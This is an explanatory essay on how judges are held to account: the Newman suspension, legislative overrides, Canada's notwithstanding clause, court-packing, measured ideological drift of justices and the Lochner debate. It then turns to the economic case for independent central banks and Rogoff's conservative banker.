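The Act lets a chief judge dismiss any complaint that is really about the merits of a ruling, but politicians file such complaints anyway. The Justice Department filed one against Boasberg over a remark at a closed meeting of the Judicial Conference and his handling of the deportation case (Judicial Council of the Sixth Circuit, *In re*, 2025). In October 2026 senior House Republicans asked the Conference to investigate a Florida judge over an order in a case about the leak of Trump's tax returns (Bublé,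 *GOP Reps. Seek Probe Of Fla. Judge's Sanctions Order*, 2026).

The hardest test of the Act has been the case of Pauline Newman. She joined the Federal Circuit, which hears patent and trade appeals, in 1984 and has written more than 300 dissents. In March 2023, when she was 95, the court's chief judge, Kimberly Moore, opened a complaint citing staff reports that mental decline kept Newman from managing her work. Moore then sat on the three-judge committee that investigated it. Newman offered reports from two doctors but refused the committee's requests for medical records and neurological tests. She asked for judges from another circuit to take over because her colleagues were both witnesses and judges in the case. In September 2023 the judicial council barred her from new cases for a year, and it has since renewed the ban. It based the order on her refusal to cooperate, which it treated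 as misconduct in itself, so it did not have to decide whether she was fit to judge.

Newman argues that a judge with no cases has no judicial power, so her colleagues have in effect removed her without an impeachment. But she still holds the title, and the council could lift the suspension under its order if she cooperated. The dispute is over whether the "office" that the Constitution protects is the appointment or the work of deciding cases, and whether a suspension that a council can renew each year is still temporary.

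No court has answered either question. The Act bars courts from reviewing disciplinary orders, and in 2001 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the only exception was a claim that part of the Act is unconstitutional on its face. Newman's claim of that kind failed in August 2025 because she accepted that the suspension power has many valid uses. The judges still wrote that she had raised "important and serious questions", according to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Kills Judge Newman's Appeal* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid*.

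Newman eventually got the change of venue she had wanted when Chief Justice Roberts transferred the investigation to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Fix the Court (2024), which campaigns for more accountable federal courts, says in an updated post that the transfer took place in August 2026 and became public on 6 October. Kass (2026), in *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer*, reported that lawyers worried the new proceeding would lack transparency. Lidgett (2026), in *Judge Newman's Former Atty Has Moved From DOJ To USPTO*, reported that the fight was still going on in mid-November. A House Republican has introduced a bill to limit such suspensions, according to Law360's *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions*.

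Hamilton opposed removing judges for failing mental powers because he expected people to use any test to settle grudges. Newman's lawyers say much the same about the case against her. The complaint may also be right, and her colleagues were in the best position to notice a decline. The three-year delay in sending the matter to judges who did not work with her has made both possibilities harder to assess.

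Discipline by colleagues can also look too lenient. In February 2026 the Eleventh Circuit's council privately reprimanded an Atlanta judge and left the judge's name out of its order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors. In June two Georgia Republicans introduced resolutions to impeach the judge over allegations of having sex in chambers and lying to investigators, according to the Associated Press' *Impeachment sought against federal judge over alleged sex in chambers* (2026).

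### Statutes and amendments that reverse rulings

In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter, a tyre-factory supervisor, had waited too long to sue over unequal pay, because the time limit ran from the original decision to pay her less. In 2009 Congress overrode the ruling with an act under which each unequal pay cheque restarts the time limit. Once past the Senate filibuster, the act needed only an ordinary majority and the president's signature, and nobody threatened to remove a judge.

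Richard Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, counted how often Congress reversed the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. In each two-year Congress, this happened an average of 12 times between 1975 and 1990, 5.8 times in the 1990s and fewer than three times between 2001 and 2012. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, counted more broadly and put the peak in the 1990s, but they also found a steep fall after 1998.

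Hasen attributes the decline in overrides to the growing distance between the parties. Overrides used to attract votes from both sides, but now they tend to pass only when one party controls both houses and the presidency. The Supreme Court also decides about half as many cases as it did in the 1980s, which leaves less to override, but this cannot fully explain the decline because, by Hasen's count, overrides fell by more than three-quarters. The decline increases judicial power because if Congress will probably never revisit a court's reading of a statute, that court has, in practice, the last word on statutes as well as on the Constitution.

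Britain's Parliament can go further than Congress in overruling judges. In 1964 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Crown owed the Burmah Oil company compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament passed the War Damage Act the next year and cancelled the claim retrospectively. Congress can change the law for pending cases, but the Supreme Court held in 1995 that it may not order courts to reopen final judgments.

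When the US Supreme Court bases a ruling on the Constitution, Congress cannot reverse it without a constitutional amendment, which the states must also approve. At least four amendments have reversed particular decisions.

| Ruling | What the Supreme Court held | Amendment that reversed it | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793) | A citizen of one state can sue another state in federal court | Eleventh (1795) | 2 |
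| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Black Americans cannot be US citizens | Fourteenth (1868) | 11, including a civil war |
| *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan* (1895) | The federal income tax is invalid | Sixteenth (1913) | 18 |
| *Oregon v. Mitchell* (1970) | Congress cannot set the voting age for state elections | Twenty-sixth (1971) | Less than 1 |

How quickly an amendment can overrule the Court depends on how widely people agree. The voting-age amendment was ratified quickly in 1971 because almost nobody wanted separate voting rolls for state and federal elections. Congress proposed a child labour amendment in 1924, after the Court had struck down two laws against child labour, but too few states ratified it. Opponents of child labour had to wait until 1941, when a Court with different judges dropped its objection.

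### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Canada has the kind of override Brutus wanted, which lets elected legislators prevail over judges on constitutional rights. Section 33 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, allows the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature to declare by ordinary majority that a law will operate "notwithstanding" certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and expression and the right to equality. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, and because no legislature may sit for more than five years, voters normally get an election before the renewal. Section 33 cannot override the right to vote or minority-language education rights.

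The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Ford* (1988) that a legislature using the notwithstanding clause, section 33 of the Charter, need not justify itself and only has to follow the correct form. Quebec relied on that ruling in 2019 when it passed Bill 21, which bars teachers, police officers and other public officials in positions of authority from wearing religious symbols at work. The province invoked the clause in the bill itself, before any court had examined the law. A trial judge called this use of the clause excessive but "legally unchallengeable under current law" (CityNews, *Quebec's Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court*, 2026).

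The federal government asked the Supreme Court to limit use of the clause, arguing that repeated use indirectly amended the Constitution. It said courts should at least be able to declare that a protected law violates rights, so that voters know what their government has done. Alberta replied that the Charter would not have been adopted without the clause, and that such declarations would make courts another "interest group" competing for voters' attention. Castanet's *Ottawa urges Supreme Court to set limits* reports both positions.

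The Court decided the case on 27 November 2026. All seven judges held that Quebec had validly invoked the clause, and most of Bill 21 remains in force. They struck down only a requirement that members of the provincial legislature sit with their faces uncovered, because it infringed the democratic rights that section 33 cannot override. The law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) explains why the Court did not declare that Bill 21 breached rights, although a majority thought the law was in breach. Four judges held that courts may make such declarations about a protected law, but one of them, Justice Sheilah Martin, saw no need for one because she would have struck down the main provisions under a separate guarantee of equality between men and women. The other three judges thought declarations improper, so there was no majority for issuing one.

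The clause does not threaten judges' jobs, and each declaration made under it expires after five years unless the legislature votes to renew it. Quebec renewed its declaration in 2024 and must decide again in 2029. The main objection is that elections poorly protect the people the clause affects most. Louis-Philippe Lampron, a law professor at Université Laval, told CityNews that minorities, because they are minorities, cannot simply rely on the ballot box.

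Governments have also become more willing to use the clause. Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have invoked it since 2019, on issues from transgender youth to political advertising, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026). When a legislature invokes the clause in advance, the public debates the law without first hearing a court's view of which rights the law infringes. The November ruling partly fixes this by letting courts give their view while the law stays in force.

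### Changing the court

Congress can also change or abolish a court instead of removing a judge or overturning a ruling. The Republicans did this in 1802 when they abolished the Federalists' sixteen new circuit judgeships. They argued that Congress could not remove a judge from his office but could abolish the office. Congress also cancelled the Supreme Court's next two sittings, so the justices could not rule on the repeal for almost a year. In *Stuart v. Laird* (1803), they upheld Congress's power to move cases between courts but did not address whether the displaced judges had lost their posts unlawfully.

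A legislature can cut short life tenure without anyone proving misconduct, as Hungary and Poland did by lowering judges' retirement ages. The US Congress was more careful in 1913, when it abolished the unpopular Commerce Court but kept its judges on as circuit judges.

Limits on jurisdiction restrict the kinds of case a court may hear. After the Civil War the army held William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for articles attacking military rule in the South. He appealed to the Supreme Court under an 1867 statute. After the Court had heard argument, Congress repealed the part of the statute that allowed the appeal, because it feared the justices would use his case to strike down its programme for the defeated states. In *Ex parte McCardle* (1869) the justices accepted the repeal and dismissed the case.

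The victory was limited. The opinion noted that the repeal had not closed every route to the Court, and a few months later the justices agreed to hear the case of another prisoner who had used an older route. In 2008 the Court struck down a law that stopped foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from challenging their detention. Stripping jurisdiction also has a drawback for its supporters, because lower courts and state judges still have to follow the precedents those supporters dislike, and the Supreme Court loses the chance to overrule them.

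The Constitution does not fix the number of justices. Congress set it at six in 1789 and changed it several times before settling on nine in 1869, sometimes for political reasons. In 1866 it passed a law shrinking the Court to seven as justices left, which denied President Andrew Johnson any appointments.

Franklin Roosevelt tried to use the same power in 1937. The Court had struck down central parts of his economic programme, and he had just won re-election by a landslide. He proposed adding a justice for every sitting one who was over 70 and did not retire, up to six, which could have produced a Court of 15. He presented this as help for overworked older justices, but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote to the Senate that the Court was up to date with its work. In March, with the bill pending, the Court upheld a state minimum wage by five votes to four, after striking down a similar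 law the year before. In May one of Roosevelt's firmest opponents on the Court announced his retirement. In July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, and it never passed.

Justice Owen Roberts cast the deciding vote in private in December 1936, several weeks before Roosevelt announced his plan to add justices, which weakens the common claim that the plan changed the Court's direction. Roberts may still have had the November election in mind. Roosevelt got the rulings he wanted, but the fight split his party and made it harder for him to pass other reforms. No president has sent Congress such a plan since. Life tenure helped defeat Roosevelt's plan, because even senators who disliked the Court's rulings could see that the next president could add justices too.

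### Waiting for vacancies

Roosevelt eventually won through ordinary appointments, having named seven of the nine justices by mid-1941. Robert Dahl argued in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) that the system normally worked this way. He calculated that a new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term. The Court's views would therefore never differ much for long from those of the governing coalition. A court might delay an important policy by several years, as with child labour, but it would seldom defeat a lasting majority.

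The argument depends on how quickly justices leave. If a nine-member court has one vacancy every 22 months, the average justice serves about 16.5 years. Steven Calabresi and James Lindgren (2006), in *Term Limits for the Supreme Court*, found that justices who left after 1970 had served 26.1 years on average, against 14.9 for those who left earlier. At the post-1970 average, a vacancy comes about every 35 months, so a president can expect 1.4 appointments per term. Vacancies also come unevenly. Jimmy Carter had none in four years, while Trump had three in his first term. Justices can time their retirement to suit a president they like, so the Court's makeup depends less on past elections and more on luck and planning, most of which fixed terms would remove.

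Appointing new judges does not affect sitting judges or past rulings and takes away no one's independence, but it makes every vacancy valuable. *Senate Confirms 2 Judges As White House Pushes Nominees* (Bublé, 2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 the White House was pressing the Senate to confirm its nominees faster before control of Congress changed parties.

### When others have to carry out the ruling

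Hamilton wrote that judges depend on the executive even to enforce their judgments, and officials can defeat a ruling by not carrying it out. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court held that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land and had wrongly imprisoned a missionary for living there. Georgia kept him in prison for most of a year after the ruling, and President Jackson did nothing to help him.

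Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) measured the effect of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in state schools. Ten years later, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the South went to school with white children. The figure reached about 91 per cent by 1972, after Congress had allowed the government to withhold money from segregated schools and officials had begun to do so. Rosenberg concluded that courts can seldom produce major social change alone. His critics reply that *Brown* helped create the movement that pushed Congress to act, an effect his school figures could not measure.

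Officials can defeat a judge most easily by failing to carry out a ruling, since this needs no vote and no two-thirds majority. It is also the least selective method, because it can be used against any ruling. Southern governors used it to keep schools segregated, and they could also have used it against a ruling that protected their own voters.

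## When have tenured judges departed from what was expected of them?

People who complain that a judge has gone astray may mean that she has disappointed the president who appointed her, given up views she once held, or stopped following the law. Only the last breaches her mandate, and it is also the hardest to prove, because lawyers disagree about what the law requires.

When a justice disappoints the president who appointed her, that may show that tenure is working. Theodore Roosevelt put Oliver Wendell Holmes on the Supreme Court in 1902 and was furious two years later when Holmes voted against his government in a major railway monopoly case. In 1952 two of Harry Truman's appointees voted against his seizure of the steel mills. In 1974 Chief Justice Warren Burger, a Nixon appointee, wrote the unanimous opinion ordering Richard Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes, and Nixon resigned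 about two weeks later. Hamilton wanted judges who would not depend on the people in power, and a justice who always ruled for her president would be acting as his agent. But a justice may also disappoint her president because she follows her own preferences instead of the law, and tenure protects her in both cases.

Some supposed betrayals did not defy the appointing president's expectations. Dwight Eisenhower appointed William Brennan, who became one of the most liberal justices of the century. But *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) points out that Eisenhower chose Brennan, a Catholic Democrat, to win Catholic votes and did not think they shared political values.

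Presidents more often want a justice whose views match theirs and will stay that way. George W. Bush promised in 2005 that in twenty years his nominee Harriet Miers would be "the same person with the same philosophy". Such constancy may not be a virtue in someone who will hear thousands of cases. But senators who confirm a justice for life can judge only her present views, so they care how long those views will last.

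### Estimating a justice's position from votes

The simplest way to look for change is to count how often a justice votes in a liberal or conservative direction each term, but Epstein and her colleagues explain that this can mislead because the cases differ from term to term. Suppose a justice sides with the defendant in nine of ten police-search cases in one term and in only one of ten in the next. She may have changed her mind. Or she may have believed throughout that a search needs a warrant, and the police lacked one in most of the first term's cases but had one in most of the second's.

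Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, two of the article's four authors, had developed a method that estimates the positions of the justices and the cases together. It gives each justice an "ideal point" on a line from liberal to conservative, and each case a "cut point" on the same line. Justices on the conservative side of the cut point will probably vote conservative, and the others liberal. If the three most liberal justices vote against the other six, the cut point probably lies between the third and fourth most liberal justices.

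In the model, the probability that a justice votes to reverse the lower court is Φ(α + βθ), where θ is her position that term, α and β describe the case, and Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The cut point is the position at which the probability is one half, θ = −α/β. A computer alternates many times between estimating the justices' positions with the case values held fixed and estimating the case values with the positions held fixed. The model also treats each justice as likely to start a term close to where she ended the last one. Overlapping careers connect the generations. For example, Earl Warren never sat with Antonin Scalia, but both sat with Brennan.

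Epstein and colleagues applied the method to the 26 justices who served at least ten terms between 1937 and 2005. Twenty-two shifted ideologically, twelve to the left, seven to the right and three in both directions. Only Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Clarence Thomas stayed roughly where they began. Martin and Quinn, in *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court*, note that most scholars had assumed justices' positions stay the same throughout their careers.

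Epstein and her colleagues measured how far the justices moved from expectations by comparing the scores with newspaper editorials written before each confirmation. The editorials predicted first-term positions well, but by the tenth term the typical error was 37 per cent larger than in the first. Even so, for justices who joined the Court from 1953 onwards, the correlation between the editorials and career-long voting was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most justices who moved did not change sides.

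Harry Blackmun departed from what was expected of him. Nixon appointed him in 1970 as a law-and-order conservative, and his first conservatism score was 1.86, close to the 1.69 that the editorials implied. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down the existing death penalty laws, and in 1976 he voted to uphold new ones. His later scores imply that from the mid-1980s he would probably have voted against the new laws too. In 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death".

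David Souter's move was steadier. When George H. W. Bush nominated him in 1990, editors rated him more conservative than they had rated Sandra Day O'Connor or Anthony Kennedy. In his first two terms he was the justice most likely to be at the Court's exact centre, and he then moved left almost every year. In the 2004 term he voted for the claimant in ten of twelve civil rights cases, compared with eleven of twelve for John Paul Stevens, the most liberal justice, and three of nine for Chief Justice William Rehnquist.

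How much a justice's drift affects the law depends on where the justice starts. Scalia moved right, but he was already so conservative that the shift would have changed few of his votes. O'Connor moved left while she was often the deciding vote. In 2003 she was one of five justices who upheld the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan's law school, and Epstein and her colleagues estimate that she would probably have voted the other way had she kept her original views. Twenty years later a Court with different members rejected such programmes.

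The article does not establish why justices move ideologically. Epstein and her colleagues note that Burger's most liberal terms fell under Jimmy Carter and his most conservative under Ronald Reagan, but they leave it to others to test whether justices adjust to whoever is president. If justices do, tenure insulates them less than it appears to.

### What the scores cannot settle

Blackmun told a reporter in 1983 that he was no more liberal than before, and he maintained that the Court had moved instead. His defence points to the main weakness of the scores, which is that they measure justices against cases and colleagues that keep changing. The justices hear different cases each year and choose most of them themselves. Colleagues also leave, so a justice can go from the Court's right to its left without changing her views.

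The method deals with much of this. Each case has its own cut point, so a harder set of cases need not look like a change in a justice's views. The justices who remain keep the scale consistent when a new one arrives. But Epstein and her colleagues state one remaining assumption in a footnote. If all nine justices became more conservative at the same rate, their votes would look exactly as they would if the cases had changed, and the method attributes the difference to the cases. A justice whose views stayed the same while the other eight became more conservative would therefore seem to have become more liberal.

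Blackmun's own decisions are better evidence than the scores that he changed. In 1994 he refused to enforce the kind of law he had upheld in 1976, and movement by his colleagues cannot explain that. Such movement could more easily explain small shifts in the scores, such as Kennedy's slight move left in his early years.

In *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (2007), Ward Farnsworth, a law professor who has defended life tenure, objected to the conclusions Epstein and her colleagues drew from their results. According to *Ideological Drift Within the United States Supreme Court*, his view is that the results show that judges' behaviour changes but not why the changes matter.

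The scores also don't measure whether votes follow the law. A justice who moves left may be moving towards the correct reading of the Constitution or away from it, and her votes look the same in both cases. Because the method attributes a shift by the whole bench to a change in the cases, it could not detect a court whose members all departed from their mandate together.

### The *Lochner* dispute

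Critics accuse the Supreme Court of departing from what was expected of it between about 1905 and 1937. The period is named after *Lochner v. New York* (1905). New York had limited bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week, in an act that both houses of its legislature passed unanimously. The state fined Joseph Lochner, who owned a bakery in Utica, for letting an employee work longer. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take away anyone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Five justices held that this liberty included the freedom to make contracts about work. They accepted that a state could restrict that freedom to protect health, safety or morals, but did not believe baking was unhealthy enough to justify the limit.

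The Court later struck down a ban on requiring workers to promise not to join a union (1915) and a minimum wage for women in Washington, DC (1923). It gave up the doctrine in 1937, when it upheld a minimum-wage law.

Critics say the justices turned their own economic opinions into constitutional law. The words "due process" suggest fair procedure, and the amendment does not mention contracts. Holmes wrote in dissent that a constitution "is not intended to embody a particular economic theory". Most liberals and many conservatives came to share this view. Robert Bork, a conservative judge whose Supreme Court nomination the Senate rejected in 1987, treated *Lochner* as the symbol of judges usurping power.

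Revisionist historians think the judges were more faithful than that. Howard Gillman argued in *The Constitution Besieged* (1993) that they were applying a principle American courts had developed throughout the nineteenth century. A legislature could regulate for the public's benefit, but it could not pass what judges called "class legislation", which took one group's side against another. In Gillman's view, the principle became unworkable when industry left workers with little bargaining power, and the judges were slow to see this.

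In *Rehabilitating Lochner* (2011), David Bernstein argues that unionised bakers and larger bakeries supported the hours limit partly to hurt small competitors, many of them immigrants. He also stresses that the Court upheld most of the economic laws it reviewed, including a ten-hour day for factory workers in 1917. That year it used similar reasoning about property to strike down a Louisville ordinance that stopped Black and white residents from moving into each other's neighbourhoods.

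Gillman's history is a good answer to the charge that the justices made up their principle, but a weaker answer to John Marshall Harlan, who also dissented in *Lochner*. Harlan accepted that there was a freedom of contract, but he cited medical evidence about flour dust and bakers' early deaths and thought the legislature was entitled to act on it. The five lawyers in the majority preferred their own impression of the trade to the legislature's judgement. Even if their principle was sound law, they applied it poorly, which is the kind of mistake McGinnis expects from a small, insulated group.

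The critics and Bernstein agree on what the Court decided, but on the critics' view it returned to its mandate in 1937, and on Bernstein's it abandoned a legitimate protection. Owen Roberts, whose vote made the difference that year, didn't explain it when asked in 1946. He said that nobody knows what makes a judge decide as he does, and that "maybe the breakfast he had has something to do with it".

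### Longer service and failing health

Justices now serve longer than the creators of life tenure foresaw. SCOTUSblog's *Life Tenure, Term Limits, and Supreme Court Justices* observes that nearly every argument for ending life tenure relies on this increase. The usual source is Calabresi and Lindgren, who found that average service rose from 14.9 years before 1970 to 26.1 years after, and average age at departure from 68.3 to 78.7. The gap has probably widened since then, and Fix the Court's *Americans (And Some Justices) Agree* puts average service since 1970 at close to 28 years.

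Calabresi and Lindgren give several reasons why justices came to serve longer. A forty-year-old white man could expect to live another 27.9 years in 1850 and another 37.3 in 2001. The work also became lighter, because the number of law clerks per justice doubled to four by 1978 and the Court's annual caseload fell from about 150 to about 80. Some justices seem to wait for a president they like. Of the 54 who resigned, 35 left under a president of the party that had appointed them, while 29 of the 49 who died in office died under a president of the other party.

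David Stras and Ryan Scott replied in *Retaining Life Tenure* (2005) that the trend depends on how one divides up the years. The justices who left between 1941 and 1970 had served for an unusually short time, 12.2 years on average, which makes the increase in the next period look dramatic. When Stras and Scott grouped the justices in fives by date of appointment, they found no unprecedented length of service.

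Calabresi and Lindgren replied that justices should be grouped by date of departure, because the question is when they leave. The longest average tenure in history was then in a recent run of departures, for every run length from five to twelve. Moving the boundaries of their periods by a year changed no average by more than 1.3 years. They also tried moving three justices who left between 1971 and 1975, including the two longest-serving, into the earlier period. The averages were then 15 years for the earlier period and 25.1 for the later one.

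Their argument is the stronger one, although the comparison with 14.9 years overstates the change. Early justices served only 7.5 years on average, partly because they had to travel long distances to hold trials, but those who left between 1821 and 1850 had served an average of 20.8 years. The recent average also covers only twelve justices.

Calabresi and Lindgren connect long service with incapacity, relying on the historian David Garrow's *Mental Decrepitude on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2000). By their count, twelve of the justices who left before 1971, about one in eight, had stayed on while mentally or physically unfit, as had five of the next eleven to leave. Part of the increase may come from better evidence, since recent justices left behind more clerks, private papers and biographers. Age is not always the cause. Charles Whittaker broke down under the strain of the work and retired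 in 1962, aged 61, after only five years.

Supreme Court Justice William Douglas had a severe stroke at the end of 1974 but would not retire. In October 1975, seven of the other eight justices agreed to postpone any case in which his vote would be decisive. Byron White objected that the Constitution gave them no power to stop a colleague from doing his job, much as Pauline Newman would argue half a century later. Douglas retired that November, after 36 years. The disciplinary system that Congress created in 1980 does not cover Supreme Court justices, so their colleagues would still have to improvise. Calabresi and Lindgren propose replacing life tenure with eighteen-year terms.

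### Who decides what the mandate is?

Outsiders can recognise a judge's incapacity, but it is harder to establish that the Supreme Court has departed from the law, because its mandate is a text and the Court has the last word on what that text means. By contrast, anyone can check the figures to see whether a central bank has missed a published inflation target.

The Supreme Court's rulings of 1935 and 2026 on protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal contradict each other. The relevant words of the Constitution had not changed in between, so the Court misread them at least once, and only the Court could rule on which reading was wrong. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of himself and his colleagues in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final".

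The justices can bind themselves to rules. McGinnis favours reading the Constitution as people understood it when they ratified it, because that ties a small court to a decision a very large majority once made. He accepts that judges cannot always do this, since constantly overturning precedent would upset arrangements people have relied on. But judges who look for the original meaning often disagree about what it was, and nobody can make them keep to the method.

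McGinnis also thinks the Court sometimes sets its ordinary rules aside in an emergency without admitting it. His examples are *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for his own use, and *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which ended the recount in a presidential election. He argues that the Federal Reserve's emergency measures are easier to withdraw afterwards because it declares them openly. His reading of the cases is generous, since a critic could call both rulings plain departures from the law.

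In his 1861 inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln accepted that a Supreme Court ruling settles the dispute between the parties, but he rejected the idea that the Court's reading of the Constitution must bind everyone. If its decisions fixed government policy on vital questions for good, he said, "the people will have ceased to be their own rulers". He had in mind the *Dred Scott* ruling of 1857, which denied Congress the power to ban slavery in the western territories. Congress banned it there anyway in 1862.

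A century after *Dred Scott*, officials in Arkansas claimed that the ruling against segregated schools did not bind them because their state had not been a party to the case. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), all nine justices signed an opinion rejecting that claim and holding that the Court's reading of the Constitution is the supreme law of the land. The officials were defending segregation, but like Lincoln in his opposition to slavery, they denied that the Court alone decides what the Constitution requires.

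## Why were central banks made independent, and did inflation fall?

The modern case for independent central banks rests on a theory in which inflation is too high even though the government wants what the public wants and the public knows this. The case for judicial tenure, by contrast, assumes that somebody in power may want an unjust ruling.

A central bank sets the interest rate at which commercial banks borrow. A cut encourages people and firms to spend, which raises output and employment for a time and tends to raise prices for longer. People have long distrusted politicians with this power. David Ricardo wrote in 1824 that a government allowed to issue paper money "would most certainly abuse it". *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025) quotes him to show that independence rests on mistrust of government. In the 1970s economists found a reason for caution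 even with honest governments.

### Promises that a government has reason to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, began with the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government would rather nobody lived there and announces that it will never pay for dams. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Its aims have not changed, but the plan that was best in advance is no longer best once people have acted. Economists call this time inconsistency.

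Taxes can have the same problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, describes a government that promises to tax savings lightly because it wants people to save. Once people have saved, a tax on those savings can no longer discourage saving, so the government would take all the income from the savings before it taxed wages. Savers foresee this and save nothing.

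Workers and firms agree on pay for the coming year based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, real wages fall, firms hire more people and unemployment falls. A government that wants more jobs is therefore tempted to allow a little more inflation than it promised. Kydland and Prescott concluded that the public would anticipate this, so inflation would be excessive and unemployment no lower than before.

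### The inflation bias in numbers

Kydland and Prescott wrote about unemployment, but the argument is easier to follow with output and round numbers. Let *y* be the gap between output and its normal level, in per cent. It depends on inflation, *π*, on the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts, *πe*, and on a shock, *ε*, such as a jump in oil prices, which averages zero over time:

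*y* = *π* − *πe* + *ε*

Suppose society likes inflation best at 2 per cent and would like output to be 4 per cent above normal. The second wish is not greedy. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, explain that taxes and unemployment benefits tend to keep employment below its most efficient level. Society's loss is then

(*π* − 2)² + *λ*(*y* − 4)²

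where *λ* is the weight that society gives to output compared with inflation. Let *λ* be 0.5, and leave shocks aside for the moment.

If the government promises 2 per cent inflation, everyone believes it and it keeps its word, output is normal and the loss is 8, all because output is lower than the government wants. If it lets inflation rise to 3.3 per cent instead, output rises 1.3 per cent above normal and the loss falls to 5.3, so it breaks the promise. If people expect 3.3 per cent next time, the government's best choice is 3.8. The process ends at 4 per cent, where the harm from any further surprise inflation would equal the benefit from the extra output.

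People get the 4 per cent inflation they expected, and output is normal. The loss is 12, compared with 8 if the government had been able to bind itself to 2 per cent. The government cannot easily return to 2 per cent on its own, because if contracts still assumed 4, output would fall 2 per cent below normal and the loss would rise to 18.

In the general case, the government treats expected inflation as fixed and chooses the inflation rate that minimizes its loss, which gives *π* − 2 = *λ*(4 − *y*). The public can't be surprised on average, so *y* averages zero and inflation averages 2 + 4*λ*. The extra 4*λ* is the inflation bias. Barro and Gordon added the assumption that the public works out the government's choice in advance, so the bias arises without the public first being fooled. In their model the government has the same preferences as the public, and the bias comes only from its inability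 to commit to a policy.

A government that puts more weight on jobs (a larger *λ*) ends up worse off, because it gets more inflation and no more output. This result gave economists an explanation for why inflation continued in the 1970s even though governments kept promising to end it.

### A banker who cares more about prices

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Rogoff proposed putting someone who does not share society's preferences in charge of monetary policy. Under the formula, appointing a banker who acts as if *λ* were 0.1 would cut average inflation to 2.4 per cent and remove four-fifths of the bias.

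The drawback is that the banker does too little to offset shocks. With *λ* at 0.5, the best response cancels a third of a shock's effect on output by letting inflation change, but the banker cancels only about 9 per cent. If an oil price rise would cut output by 3 per cent, society would prefer inflation to rise by 1 point so that output falls by only 2 per cent. The banker lets inflation rise by less than 0.3 points, and output falls by 2.7 per cent.

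The table compares four arrangements when shocks have a standard deviation of 2 per cent of output.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Share of a shock offset | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that cannot commit itself (*λ* = 0.5) | 4% | 33% | 13.3 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (*λ* = 0) | 2% | 0% | 10.0 |
| Rogoff's banker (*λ* = 0.1) | 2.4% | 9% | 9.8 |
| Ideal rule that nobody can break | 2% | 33% | 9.3 |

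Rogoff's banker does better than the government unless shocks are very large, with a standard deviation above 6.6 per cent of output. He also does slightly better than a banker who cares only about inflation. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. In the example, the best *λ* for the banker is about 0.08, rising to about 0.14 if the typical shock is 3 per cent. Susanne Lohmann later added an override for the largest shocks, with a penalty for using it.

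The arrangement works only if the government cannot replace the central banker at will. Once workers have signed contracts that assume 2.4 per cent inflation, a government with *λ* at 0.5 would prefer 3.5 per cent, and the quickest way to get it is to replace him with someone more willing to allow it. If people expect that, they will expect 4 per cent from the start. Rogoff's scheme therefore depends on long terms and removal only for cause, although his model simply assumes them.

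### Other ways to keep the promise

Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) that the original theorists, Kydland and Prescott and later Barro and Gordon, were arguing for a fixed rule rather than an independent central bank. A rule needs only a technical office to apply it. But nobody can write a rule that foresees every shock, and a simple one, such as fixed growth in the money supply, may make output swing more than a well-meaning government would.

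A government may also keep inflation low because it will face the same public again. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, showed that concern for reputation can partly replace a formal rule. But inflation rises back towards its level under full discretion when the government discounts the future heavily, as it does six months before an election.

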